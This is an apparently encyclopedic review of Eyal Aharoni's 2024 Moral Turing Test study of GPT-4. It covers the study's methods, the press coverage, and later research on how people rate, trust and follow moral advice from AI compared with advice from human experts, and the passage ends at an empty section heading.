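# Reception and critiques of Eyal Aharoni's Moral Turing Test study of GPT-4

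## What the 2024 study did, what it found and how it was reported

In April 2024, a team led by Eyal Aharoni, a psychologist at Georgia State University, published *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), a study of how people judge moral explanations written by a machine. The researchers gave US adults pairs of short texts on why an act was or was not wrong, one written by a university student and the other by GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to reply to prompts, and in 2023 it was the most powerful model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Participants did not know that a machine was involved, and they rated GPT-4's texts higher on most qualities. When the researchers then told them that a computer had written one text in each pair, participants could usually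 identify which one.

### The Moral Turing Test

The experiment adapts a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser applied the idea to ethics in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). Their Moral Turing Test restricts the conversation to morality, and the machine passes if judges cannot tell its moral discourse from a human's. The test is attractive because researchers can use it without first settling which ethical theory is correct.

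Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that talking well about morality differs from acting well, so they sketched a second version of the test in which the judge reads descriptions of what a human and a machine did, with identifying details removed. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, doubt that this helps much. They argue that a description of an act is still not the act, and that a person can be very good at saying it is right to help others without ever helping anyone.

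Another difficulty is that a machine might stand out because it behaves consistently better than people do, and it would then fail a test of indistinguishability. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed the comparative Moral Turing Test, in which judges compare the moral discourse or conduct of a human and a machine, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, give a practical reason for preferring this version: a machine that merely matched people would be as fallible as they are, and we have grounds to ask more of machines. Their standard is stricter than Allen, Varner and Zinser's, since they want to know which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a range of situations.

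Aharoni and colleagues ran a version of both tests that they accurately called "modified". Their judges did not converse with anyone, and GPT-4 was not told to pose as a human. The judges compared explanations of other people's acts, so the study covers moral talk but not conduct. The researchers wanted to reproduce the way most people use a chatbot, with one question, one answer and the default settings.

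### Ten transgressions and twenty answers

The scenarios came from Aharoni's earlier research on two kinds of wrongdoing. Five describe moral transgressions, which typically harm someone and which people judge wrong whatever the authorities say: someone robs a person at gunpoint, punches a pizza delivery boy, charges a credit card, shoots a dog or sets a fire. The other five describe breaches of social convention that directly harm nobody: someone wears a T-shirt to a funeral, eats with their fingers in a restaurant, eats in the boss's office or tries on a shirt in a store, or a man wears a skirt to work.

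The human answers came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who explained in a few sentences why they thought each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters ranked the answers. They checked that each answer had at least 150 characters, addressed the question and gave at least one moral reason, and they scored how much they agreed with it and how good they thought it was. The experiment used the top-ranked answer to each scenario.

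GPT-4 received the same scenarios and the same question. Its first attempts were much longer than the students' answers, so the researchers added an instruction to answer directly and in no more than 600 characters. They kept the first reply to each question that met the limit. They also corrected grammar in both sets of answers and cut phrases such as "in my opinion", which began nearly all of GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's answers were still longer, averaging 405 characters against the students' 324.

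The selection favoured the humans, because it set the best answer from a pool against GPT-4's first try. This advantage was smaller than it sounds, because the pool came from beginners in philosophy who wrote a few sentences each, and the ranking depended partly on whether two raters happened to agree with the writers. Aharoni and his colleagues suggest using writers trained in ethics as a harder test.

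The one pair of answers printed in the article itself concerns a man who wants money for drugs, follows a passerby into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. Both answers condemn the man, so a reader's preference between them would depend on their explanations. The student argues that he hurt an innocent man whether or not he pulled the trigger, that his intentions were wrong from the start, and that he robbed "a hard-working person" to feed an addiction (the scenario doesn't mention whether the victim works hard). GPT-4's answer cites the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and adds that spending the money on drugs "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm".

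### What the blind ratings showed

The researchers recruited judges through Prolific, an online panel, and matched them to the US adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. Of 363 people who consented, 299 completed the survey, the figure given in the abstract. Thirteen of them failed attention or comprehension checks, which left 286 for the analysis. About half had at least a bachelor's degree, and few had used LLMs much in the previous month.

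Each participant first rated the quality of the texts blind, without knowing whether a human or a machine had written them. The two answers to a scenario appeared side by side, with the left and right positions balanced across participants. Each participant answered ten questions about every pair, a hundred in total, by choosing A, B or "no preference". The questions included which response they agreed with more and which responder was more morally virtuous. All of them concerned perceived quality, meaning how good readers judge a moral explanation to be, not whether it is correct.

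For each of the ten qualities, the researchers added up a participant's choices over the ten pairs, counting −1 for GPT-4, +1 for the student and 0 for no preference. A score could range from −10, if the participant favoured GPT-4 every time, to +10. The overall score was the average of the ten scores, and its median was −1.40.

If a participant never abstained, a difference of 1.4 across ten choices means 5.7 for GPT-4 and 4.3 for the student. If the participant abstained on four pairs, the same difference means 3.7 to 2.3, which gives GPT-4 a larger share of the choices made. The table shows the split without abstentions for each quality that Aharoni and colleagues measured.

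| Quality | Median score | Equivalent choices out of ten, GPT-4 to student, with no abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | −3 | 6.5 to 3.5 |
| Rational | −2 | 6 to 4 |
| Agreement with the answer | −2 | 6 to 4 |
| Trustworthy | −1 | 5.5 to 4.5 |
| Virtuous | −1 | 5.5 to 4.5 |
| Better person | −1 | 5.5 to 4.5 |
| Fair | −1 | 5.5 to 4.5 |
| Compassionate | 0 | 5 to 5 |
| Emotional | 0 | 5 to 5 |
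| Biased | 0 | 5 to 5 |
| Overall | −1.40 | 5.7 to 4.3 |

GPT-4's lead was largest on intelligence and rationality. It was small but statistically significant on the qualities closest to moral character, such as virtue and being a better person. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not differ significantly after the researchers corrected for running ten tests. The median compassion score was zero, but individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.85, so many participants leaned one way or the other and their ratings cancelled out.

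The article describes the overall effect as large, with r = −0.64, and here it is easy to go wrong. This r comes from dividing the test statistic z by the square root of the number of participants:

r = z / √N = −10.88 / √286 ≈ −0.64

The r of −0.64 comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks participants by how far their scores lie from zero and then compares the rank totals for positive and negative scores. It reflects how consistently people preferred GPT-4 and depends very little on how strongly they preferred it. If every participant's score were halved, r would still be −0.64. The study found a modest preference that most participants shared, which counts as a "large" effect on this measure.

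Participants who favoured GPT-4 on one of the ten qualities also tended to favour it on the others (Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of agreement between items, was 0.82), so the ten results are not fully separate findings. The researchers needed that agreement to justify an overall average, but it could also have arisen because participants formed a good general impression that influenced their answers to each question.

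In an exploratory analysis, the preference for GPT-4 was stronger on the moral transgressions than on the conventional ones, with medians of −0.90 and −0.40 on a scale from −5 to +5. Aharoni and his colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its verdicts on the serious cases more impartially and with more nuance than the students did.

### Picking out the machine

After participants had rated the texts, the researchers asked who they thought had written them. The options were high school students, undergraduates, graduate students in philosophy and "some other source", with no mention of computers, so as not to suggest the idea. Only seven people (2.5%) named a machine, while more than half chose undergraduates. Some of the others may have suspected a machine but seen little reason to say so, given the options. Still, it is fair to conclude that the great majority believed people had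 written the texts when they rated them.

The researchers then tested source identification. They told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, showed them the pairs again and asked which answer was the computer's. The median participant got seven out of ten right, although the researchers had predicted that participants would do no better than guessing. Accuracy ranged from 58% for the pair about the fire to 82% for the pair about the shirt in the store, and it was significantly above chance for nine of the ten pairs.

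GPT-4 thus passed the comparative test and failed the ordinary one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized the machine's answers by their quality, which would reconcile the two results. They also suggest word choice and length as possible clues, and participants named these differences most often when asked how the texts differed.

The study's own data give some reason to doubt that participants recognised GPT-4 by the superior quality of its answers. If they had, they should have identified it more easily where they most preferred its answers. They preferred its answers most on the moral transgressions, but identified it slightly less often there, in 70% of judgements against 73% for the conventional ones. The gap is small and rests on five scenarios of each kind, so it doesn't refute the explanation. But Aharoni and his colleagues report no check of whether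 the quality ratings predicted accuracy, which their explanation needed, although they checked age, education, politics and experience with LLMs and found that none did.

### The warning, and what the press made of it

Aharoni and his co-authors warn that if people regard these systems as more virtuous and trustworthy, they "might uncritically accept and act upon questionable advice". The article ends with a call for research and for technical, legal and business safeguards. The authors do not claim that GPT-4 is morally intelligent, and they give reasons to doubt it.

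This warning is reasonable, but it goes beyond what the experiment tested. Nobody in the study received advice or had a decision to make. The participants compared explanations of strangers' misdeeds, and most believed that both authors were human. When asked how willing they would be to consult an AI for moral advice, they gave an average answer of 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint. They also leaned towards regulating moral information from chatbots. People may behave differently from how they answer a survey, though, and they can't be wary of a machine-written text if they don't know that a machine wrote it. The study is most directly relevant to that last case.

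Much of this caution was missing from the public coverage. Georgia State University's announcement, which Neuroscience News ran under the headline *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, described the preference for the machine's answers as overwhelming. That is a fair description of how many people leaned towards GPT-4, but it badly overstates how far they leaned. The headline is less accurate still, because the study had no standard of correct moral judgement for measuring who performed better. The Jerusalem Post reported that most people would find the AI's answer better and "more moral". The phrase has some basis, since participants did answer a question about moral virtue, but GPT-4's lead on that question was among its narrower ones.

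In the same announcement, Aharoni said the findings suggested that "a computer could technically pass a moral Turing test" and could "fool us in its moral reasoning". GPT-4 did pass the comparative test, but it failed the ordinary one, which tests whether a machine can fool people. Aharoni had acknowledged that failure a few lines earlier. The most charitable reading is that he meant the first half of the experiment, when hardly anyone suspected a machine.

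Aharoni went further in his remarks to the psychology news site PsyPost. In Dolan (2024), *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, he said people recognised the AI "because it was too good", omitting the study's qualifier "potentially", and spoke of "a sort of tipping point in our history". He described the introductory philosophy students as "college-educated adults". He was more cautious about what should follow. He wanted others to replicate the work, compared chatbots to a psychopathic personality, articulate but without emotional checks, and warned that people might trust their answers more than they should.

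Dolan also reported that participants could distinguish the AI's responses "in about 80% of cases". In the article, 80.1% is the share of participants who were right more than half the time, which includes anyone who got six pairs out of ten. Accuracy across all individual judgements averages about 71%.

Reynolds (2024), in *AI's moral musings seem more convincing than humans'*, written for the British Psychological Society, reported this figure correctly. She described the answers only as they seemed to readers, and noted that structure, word choice and length might explain why the machine was easy to spot. To explain the ratings, she suggested that a system trained mostly on Western writing is likely to echo generally accepted moral positions, which readers may find more persuasive.

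The study compared GPT-4 with beginners, and readers disagree about whether its advantage would hold against expert ethicists. They also disagree about whether participants were responding to moral reasoning or to writing style. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that it was style. A third disagreement is whether high ratings are evidence of moral competence, the ability to recognise and weigh morally relevant considerations and to judge on that basis, or only of an ability to produce text that people approve of.

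## Later tests against expert ethicists, and what readers do when told the source

The obvious objection to the 2024 study is that beating undergraduates shows little, for two reasons. The human answers came from beginners in philosophy, so GPT-4 might have lost to a professional ethicist. The judges also had no special training, and might have missed mistakes that a specialist would catch. Using better writers would address only the first problem. If lay readers can't recognise good moral reasoning, their preference for GPT-4 over a professor would mean as little as their preference for it over a student.

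Aharoni and colleagues suggested using writers trained in ethics for the source-identification task, since better human answers might make the machine harder to identify. Lay people would still have judged the answers. Other researchers have tried expert writers and, on a much smaller scale, expert judges.

### Expert writers, lay judges

In November 2023, five months before Aharoni's article, Howe, Fay and colleagues published *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*. They gave GPT-4 five randomly chosen questions from each of ten advice columns. About 400 people recruited online each read one question with GPT-4's answer and the columnist's, not knowing who had written which. They tended to find GPT-4's answer more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall. It was also about twice as long, averaging 281 words against the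 columnists' 142. The researchers therefore repeated the survey with another 400 people and a word limit that brought the two averages within a word of each other. Readers still favored GPT-4's answers on all five measures.

These columnists were professionals, but few were ethicists. The ten columns included Miss Manners, Ask a Manager, and The Ethicist, in which Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, answers moral questions from New York Times readers. Only five of the fifty questions came from The Ethicist.

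When Howe and colleagues revealed that a computer had written one of the two answers, participants could not tell which. In the first survey 54% guessed correctly, and in the second 49% did. This fits Aharoni's idea that better human writers would make the computer's answers harder to identify. But Howe's participants had read only one pair of answers before guessing, while Aharoni's had read ten.

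In May 2024, a month after Aharoni's article, *Large Language Models as Moral Experts?* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, with Appiah alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two studies. In one, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by the older GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of other members of the public. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but there was no significant difference in nuance. That exception matters because nuance is arguably what one would consult a philosopher for. Unlike Howe's participants, the people in this study often recognised the AI's text.

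The full title of the preprint ended with "GPT-4o Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance". Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) published the work in *Scientific Reports* as *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. They also changed the abstract's description of GPT-4o's advice from "more moral" than Appiah's to "slightly more moral". The new wording is better because "rivals" suits a small difference and "perceived" makes clear that the 900 raters were reporting their impressions. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to ranking the casual judgement of crowd workers above Appiah's.

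Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that some of the columns Dillion's team used predate GPT-4o's training cutoff. Appiah's published answers to those questions may therefore have been in its training data, and the model could have reused his best points. Nobody has shown that it did, but a lead this small might depend on it. The same concern applies to Howe's study, whose oldest questions date from November 2019.

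### Expert judges

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, avoided this problem by using twenty Ethicist columns that appeared after GPT-4's release in March 2023. They collected their ratings that autumn, and Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) released a working paper in October, so this test of expert judges predates Aharoni's article. It was not published in full until March 2026.

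They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that differences in style would not decide the outcome. GPT-4 had also read many of his earlier columns. Terwiesch told Scientific American that it had learned to imitate Appiah "by looking over his shoulder". This made the comparison of content fairer than it was under Aharoni's default settings, but some of GPT-4's performance came from imitating Appiah.

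The researchers invited 18 experts: 13 academics from universities in the US and Europe, four pastors and a rabbi. Seventeen responded. Another 69 Wharton MBA students and 100 online participants from Prolific also judged the advice. The experts didn't know the source of the advice they rated, which kept them from favouring one, but they were a small group and not a random or representative sample of ethicists. In Knowledge at Wharton's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026), Terwiesch recalls hiring "my pastor friends".

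Some judges saw one piece of advice per dilemma, either Appiah's or GPT-4's, and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher across the three groups, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48. The difference was not significant, and the interval makes a large advantage for either unlikely. Appiah's advice was probably at most about a quarter of a point more useful to these readers than GPT-4's.

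The other judges saw both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Meincke and colleagues report the uncertainty in log-odds, which this formula turns into a share of choices:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b))

For the experts, the log-odds b of choosing GPT-4's advice could plausibly lie between −0.67 and 1.10, which corresponds to a share p between 34% and 75%.

| Judges | Choices for GPT-4's advice | 95% interval, converted to a share |
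|---|---|---|
| Experts | 55.5% | 34% to 75% |
| MBA students | 51.3% | 43% to 60% |
| Online participants | 59.6% | 53% to 67% |
| All three groups | 57% | 50% to 64% |

When the groups were analysed separately, only the online participants showed a significant preference. Just eleven experts did this task, and the interval for their preference runs from choosing Appiah two times out of three to choosing GPT-4 three times out of four. Meincke and colleagues reasonably attribute the lack of significance to the small sample, but a sample that small also doesn't support their conclusion that experts judge the two kinds of advice "equally valuable". In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Meincke called the result "a super close tie". That fits the ratings of all three groups well enough, but the experts' preference could lie far to either side of a tie.

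The researchers discarded any answer given within 20 seconds of the dilemma appearing on screen. This removed 46 answers from the MBA students, about 15% of that group's total, and 16 from the online participants, but none from the experts, which suggests that the experts took more care.

Research on medical advice suggests that lay judges can miss problems that experts notice. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, physicians checked 100 of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions and flagged 16 as potentially harmful. Patients found those 16 as useful and empathetic as the rest, while physicians rated them clearly lower for usefulness and correctness. But only one of the 16 was flagged by more than one of the three physicians who checked it, so experts also disagree about what is harmful. Experts don't always rate AI advice lower, either. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental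 health clinicians blindly compared GPT-4's psychological advice with that of expert columnists in a Swedish newspaper and rated GPT-4's as comparable or better. The medical results make it risky to assume that lay and expert judges of ethical advice would agree, and seventeen people are too few to test whether they do.

According to Terwiesch, who exchanged emails with Appiah after the study, Appiah thinks readers like the AI's advice because it is persuasive and because the AI's broad training lets it find a "cultural average". Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that he agrees, but he also said that everyone now has access to "the highest quality ethical advice". That claim is hard to reconcile with Appiah's explanation, since advice can be persuasive and close to the average opinion without being especially good.

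### What changes when readers know the source

All these judges rated the advice without being told its source. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice know they are talking to a machine, which might make them more careful. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. If this aversion is strong, it somewhat weakens Aharoni's warning that people might accept a chatbot's moral advice uncritically.

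Howe and colleagues found signs of it. Their participants mostly preferred GPT-4's answers, but 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second said they would want a human to answer their own questions. But the participants never learned which answer was the computer's, so many may not have realised they had preferred it.

Meincke and colleagues tested this directly in a second experiment with 642 online participants, following a plan the journal had approved in advance. Each participant saw five of the twenty dilemmas. One group saw no advice and said whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. Another group read both pieces of advice with their sources shown and preferred GPT-4's in 46.8% of cases. Participants who read the same advice with the sources hidden preferred GPT-4's in 53.7% of cases.

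The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may be partly due to a change in the question. The group that saw no advice said whom they would prefer to receive advice from, while the other two groups said which piece of advice was "more useful to the reader". Someone could want a human adviser and still find the machine's text more useful. Meincke and colleagues present the rise as people overcoming their aversion once they see how good the advice is, but acknowledge that the new wording may explain part of it. The experiment cannot show how large that part is.

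The two groups that read the advice answered the same question about the same texts, so the comparison is sound. Naming the source lowered the share who preferred GPT-4's advice by about seven percentage points. That difference is the experiment's best measure of algorithm aversion, and it is much smaller than the abstract's figures suggest. The 72.6%, 53.2% and 46.3% that the abstract presents as falling levels of aversion are the shares who preferred the human option. The last figure can't measure aversion to machines, because the people in that group didn't know which text came from one.

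Participants did pay attention to what the advice said. On four of the twenty dilemmas, people who had read the AI's advice viewed the AI less favorably than people who had not. These dilemmas, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear, were less emotional than the rest. In them, Appiah had told readers plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was abstract.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) isolated the effect of the label by keeping the advice identical. Its four studies had 2,604 participants in total. In the first, about a thousand people in the UK considered life-and-death dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a group in hiding, and then read a one-sentence recommendation attributed to either a human expert or an AI. They trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely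 on it again, and would have blamed someone more for following its advice. Even participants who agreed with the advice were less confident that they would agree with the adviser next time if it was an AI, as if they thought the AI was more likely to have been right by chance.

*Me vs. the machine?* found a similar effect for general life advice, where readers preferred ChatGPT's only when they didn't know where it came from. *A moral Turing test* found that people agree less with a moral judgement if they believe an AI wrote it.

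Researchers disagree about whether this discount is a problem. Meincke and colleagues treat it mainly as an obstacle to useful advice. They suggest that organisations might let people read the arguments before learning the source, though they concede this raises questions about manipulation. For anyone who shares Aharoni's worry, the discount is a safeguard, and hiding the source would remove it. Which view is right depends on whether the advice deserves its high ratings, which we can't determine by counting how many people prefer it.

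### Whether people follow advice they distrust

The evidence so far suggests that lower trust in AI moral advisers mostly doesn't make people less likely to follow their advice, so it offers little protection. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, yet still moved their moral judgements towards the AI's advice. In four studies for a doctoral thesis at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how far AI and human advisers swayed people.

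Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, come closest to testing Aharoni's warning. GPT-4o wrote short arguments for the generous and selfish options in everyday conflicts, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer online who will pay $300. The researchers told some of their 189 participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants who read selfish advice gave more selfish judgements than those who read generous advice, by roughly 13 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. The label made no significant difference, although participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable.

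A second experiment, with 490 people, gave participants a reason to distrust the machine. They first asked their own questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had set up to be either helpful or useless. The useless version suggested daily interpretive dance sessions to one person who asked about teammates not doing their share of a group project. Participants rated this version very poorly, but when it then gave one of the sensible-looking arguments from the first experiment, it swayed them about as much as the helpful version did.

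The third experiment tested what made the advice persuasive. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people and gave either good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated if it sold for only $200. The recommendation without reasons, which was padded with a restatement of the dilemma, shifted judgements about seven points towards the selfish option, roughly as far as the one with good reasons. The absurd reasons shifted judgements about seven points the other way, but the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it. No group reread the dilemma without a recommendation, so rereading may account for some of the shift.

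Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it without weighing its reasons themselves. If so, "uncritically" is too strong a word for how people treat moral advice from a chatbot, since they do reject nonsense. But wrong advice that sounds sensible would pass the same check, and that is the kind that worried Aharoni and his co-authors.

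## Whether readers rated the reasoning or the writing, and how far one model's answers generalise

If people accept moral advice once it sounds sensible, as Landes and colleagues concluded, they might rate an answer highly for its writing rather than its reasoning. Warren, Nichols, Petersen, Shalin and Almor raised this objection to the 2024 study in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, which appeared in November 2025 in *Scientific Reports*, the journal that had published the original article. The title attributes the perceived moral superiority of GPT-4's answers to their language. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, by Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), summarises the argument as a claim that specialised language and sophisticated wording predispose people to see a machine as morally superior.

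Aharoni and Eddy Nahmias, a co-author of the 2024 article, published a reply in the same journal. Liew and colleagues cite both the reply and the 2024 article for the view that linguistic and structural cues may shape how intelligent people think an LLM is. The 2024 article had already allowed for that possibility. The remaining dispute is over how much of the preference is due to style, and whether anyone can separate style from content at all.

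### Style in the original answers

GPT-4's answers were on average a quarter longer than the students'. Even its shortest answer, at 331 characters, was longer than the average student answer. The students' answers varied more in length, though, and their longest reached 560 characters. The researchers adjusted the line spacing on screen to make the difference less obvious. When participants were later asked how the two sources differed, 70% named word choice and 70% named length. Fewer mentioned how emotional the explanations were (58%), how rational they were (48%) or the variety of reasons (40%).

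Participants were explaining how the texts differed, not why they preferred one, so these figures don't show that GPT-4's ratings were due to its style. A reader can notice that a text is longer without liking it more. The answers are also only a rough guide to how the texts differed, since 37% named grammar as a difference even though the researchers had corrected the grammar in both sets.

Aharoni and colleagues answered the style objection in advance. They wrote that style and content "could be conceptually hard to separate", because people use word choice to work out what a text means and therefore how good it is. The two answers about the robbery support this. GPT-4's phrase about the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" is more formal than the student's remark that the robber hurt an innocent man, but it also gives a different reason, which would still apply if the victim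 had been unharmed.

This defence works less well for length and polish, because a writer can give the same reason in twenty words or in forty. The researchers kept the difference in length because real chatbot answers are rarely cut to a word count. They recommended that later studies match length more closely or use illustrations instead of language.

Length alone probably doesn't explain why readers preferred GPT-4's answers. Howe and colleagues matched the length of the answers in their study of advice columns, and readers still preferred GPT-4's. Other aspects of style are harder to rule out. When Meincke and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate Appiah's style, its advantage in rated usefulness almost disappeared, but the comparison was also with Appiah himself, a much better writer than the undergraduates in Aharoni's study.

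Researchers could better separate the effects of reasoning and writing by putting GPT-4's reasons in the students' style and the students' reasons in GPT-4's style, then testing whether readers gave higher ratings to GPT-4's reasons or to its style.

### Making a machine's text look human

*A moral Turing test*, which Garcia, Qian and Palminteri published in August 2026, comes close to half of that experiment. The researchers used 60 scenarios from earlier research in moral psychology. Some had no moral stakes, such as deciding whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one, and the rest were "personal" ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Thirty people answered each scenario with a yes or no and a short justification. Two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5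 family, davinci-002 and the later davinci-003, each did the same thirty times.

Another 230 people, nine in ten of them in the UK, each judged about 45 of these answers. They knew that some came from a machine and earned five cents for every source they identified correctly. They also said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification, and the researchers averaged the two into an agreement score. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the machine was davinci-002 and 71% when it was davinci-003.

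Across both models, participants agreed more with the human answers in non-moral scenarios and more with the machine's answers in personal dilemmas, with no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas. They also agreed less with answers they thought came from a machine, regardless of who wrote them. But participants judged both the source and the content, so some may have decided that an answer came from a machine because they disliked it. Myers and Everett's experiment is better evidence that the label itself lowers trust, because the researchers chose the labels.

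To test the effect of style, Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's justifications to look human. They told it to keep the meaning, use simple language, imitate examples by real people and make an occasional spelling mistake. Participants then found the machine harder to spot. In personal dilemmas, their accuracy fell below 60% and they no longer preferred its answers. The researchers conclude that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable people find a moral judgement.

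The problem with this conclusion is that the researchers rewrote only davinci-002's answers. Readers' preference for the machine in personal dilemmas was clear only for davinci-003 and was not statistically significant for davinci-002, so the rewriting may have removed a preference that was barely there.

The rewriting also removed content. GPT-3.5 had to avoid abstract concepts and keep each justification under 120 characters. One of davinci-002's original answers, on whether a parent should kill a son to save the rest of the family, runs to more than 300 characters. It argues that human life is inherently valuable and that nobody should have to sacrifice one life for others. Both points would be hard to fit within the limit, so if readers liked the shorter version less, the reason might be the lost argument rather than the change in prose.

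The researchers' other analysis suggests the opposite. In the original texts, an answer's length, typos and first-person wording all predicted whether participants thought a human had written it, but none predicted whether they agreed with it. First-person wording did predict agreement in the rewritten set. The researchers conclude from the results for the original texts that changing such basic features does not affect moral judgement, which is hard to reconcile with their reading of the rewriting experiment.

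The article suggests that surface features affect agreement only through readers' guesses about the source, which could reconcile the two. But if typos make an answer look human, and people agree more with answers that look human, typos should raise agreement at least slightly. Either that effect is too weak to detect or something cancels it, perhaps that typos also make a writer look careless.

The content of the answers seems to have mattered more than the writing. In a separate vocabulary analysis, words about costs and benefits, such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. These words reflect what an answer recommends. In personal dilemmas, davinci-003 endorsed the harmful act less often than the human writers did, and most readers were also reluctant to endorse it. The agreement score covers both the verdict and the justification,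 so some of the preference for davinci-003 may be a preference for its verdicts.

So the study gives the style objection only weak support.

### Whether a warm or competent tone is enough

*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao that varied an adviser's manner. In it, 447 people in China chatted about stress for about six minutes with a bot that was either warm and used emojis or formal and efficient. Participants then read a dilemma in which lives either were or were not at risk. The bot gave a scripted recommendation that either accepted harm to one person for the sake of others or refused to cause harm.

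Tone by itself had little effect on perceived moral agency, the extent to which people thought the bot could make deliberate choices and be responsible for them. Participants tended to trust the warm bot more when the stakes were low, but they attributed more moral agency to the formal one when lives were at risk, especially if it recommended the trade-off.

This counts against the idea that a single style makes any moral advice look good. But a tone that suited the occasion did help, and GPT-4's impersonal prose might have suited robbery and arson better than a student's. That could explain the larger preference for GPT-4 on the moral transgressions in the 2024 study, but so could better reasons. Zhang and Zhao's participants also knew they were talking to a machine, and they judged the adviser rather than comparing two explanations.

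Liew and colleagues surveyed 758 people, who imagined asking an LLM for moral advice. Those who found such systems more likeable and intelligent also rated them as more moral. This could reflect the general good impression that critics suspect influenced GPT-4's ratings, but a survey at a single point in time can't show which opinion came first.

The critics claim in their title that style "drives" the ratings, but none of these other experiments supports so strong a claim. Style probably contributed. Landes and colleagues found that a padded recommendation without reasons swayed people about as much as one with good reasons, which would be surprising if readers were mainly weighing arguments. But this evidence doesn't show how much of GPT-4's lead would remain if a student's reasons were written in equally polished prose.

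### Many readers, few answers

Even if style had no effect on readers' ratings, the 2024 study compared only ten answers by GPT-4 with ten by students, however many people read them.

If GPT-4 were asked about the robbery a hundred times, sixty of its answers might be better than the best student's and forty worse. If the researchers happened to use one of the sixty, nearly all of their 286 readers might prefer it. Having ten thousand readers would make the result for that answer more certain, but it would not reveal the forty worse ones.

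The same point holds for the choice of scenarios, and a standard formula shows how much it matters. Leaving out a small term for chance in individual ratings, the uncertainty in GPT-4's average lead is

standard error = √(σᵣ² / n + σₛ² / k)

Here n is the number of readers and k the number of scenarios. The term σᵣ measures how much readers differ in their overall preference, and σₛ measures how much GPT-4's lead differs between scenarios, including chance variation in the answers it gave. If both are 1, then 286 readers and ten scenarios give a standard error of 0.32. A hundred times as many readers would leave it at 0.32, while ten more scenarios would reduce it to 0.23.

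The significance test in the 2024 article accounted for variation between readers but not between answers. Its very small p-value is good evidence that other Americans would prefer these ten texts, but much weaker evidence that they would prefer ten new answers from GPT-4.

Aharoni and colleagues justified taking GPT-4's first answer to each question by arguing that its training on a huge body of human text was already a process of selection. That may explain why its answers are good on average, but not how much they vary. They acknowledged elsewhere in the article that LLM outputs vary at random, depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and change as companies update their models. They suggested that later studies reword the prompts, collect several answers to each, repeat this over time and include other models.

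Later work has reduced the concern about scenarios. Howe's and Dillion's teams each used fifty questions, and readers still tended to favour the machine's answers, although these studies concerned advice and used different human writers. Garcia and colleagues sampled more thoroughly, collecting thirty answers from each model to every scenario. Their results were less uniform, since the machine's answers did worse than the human ones on the non-moral questions.

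### The same question in different words

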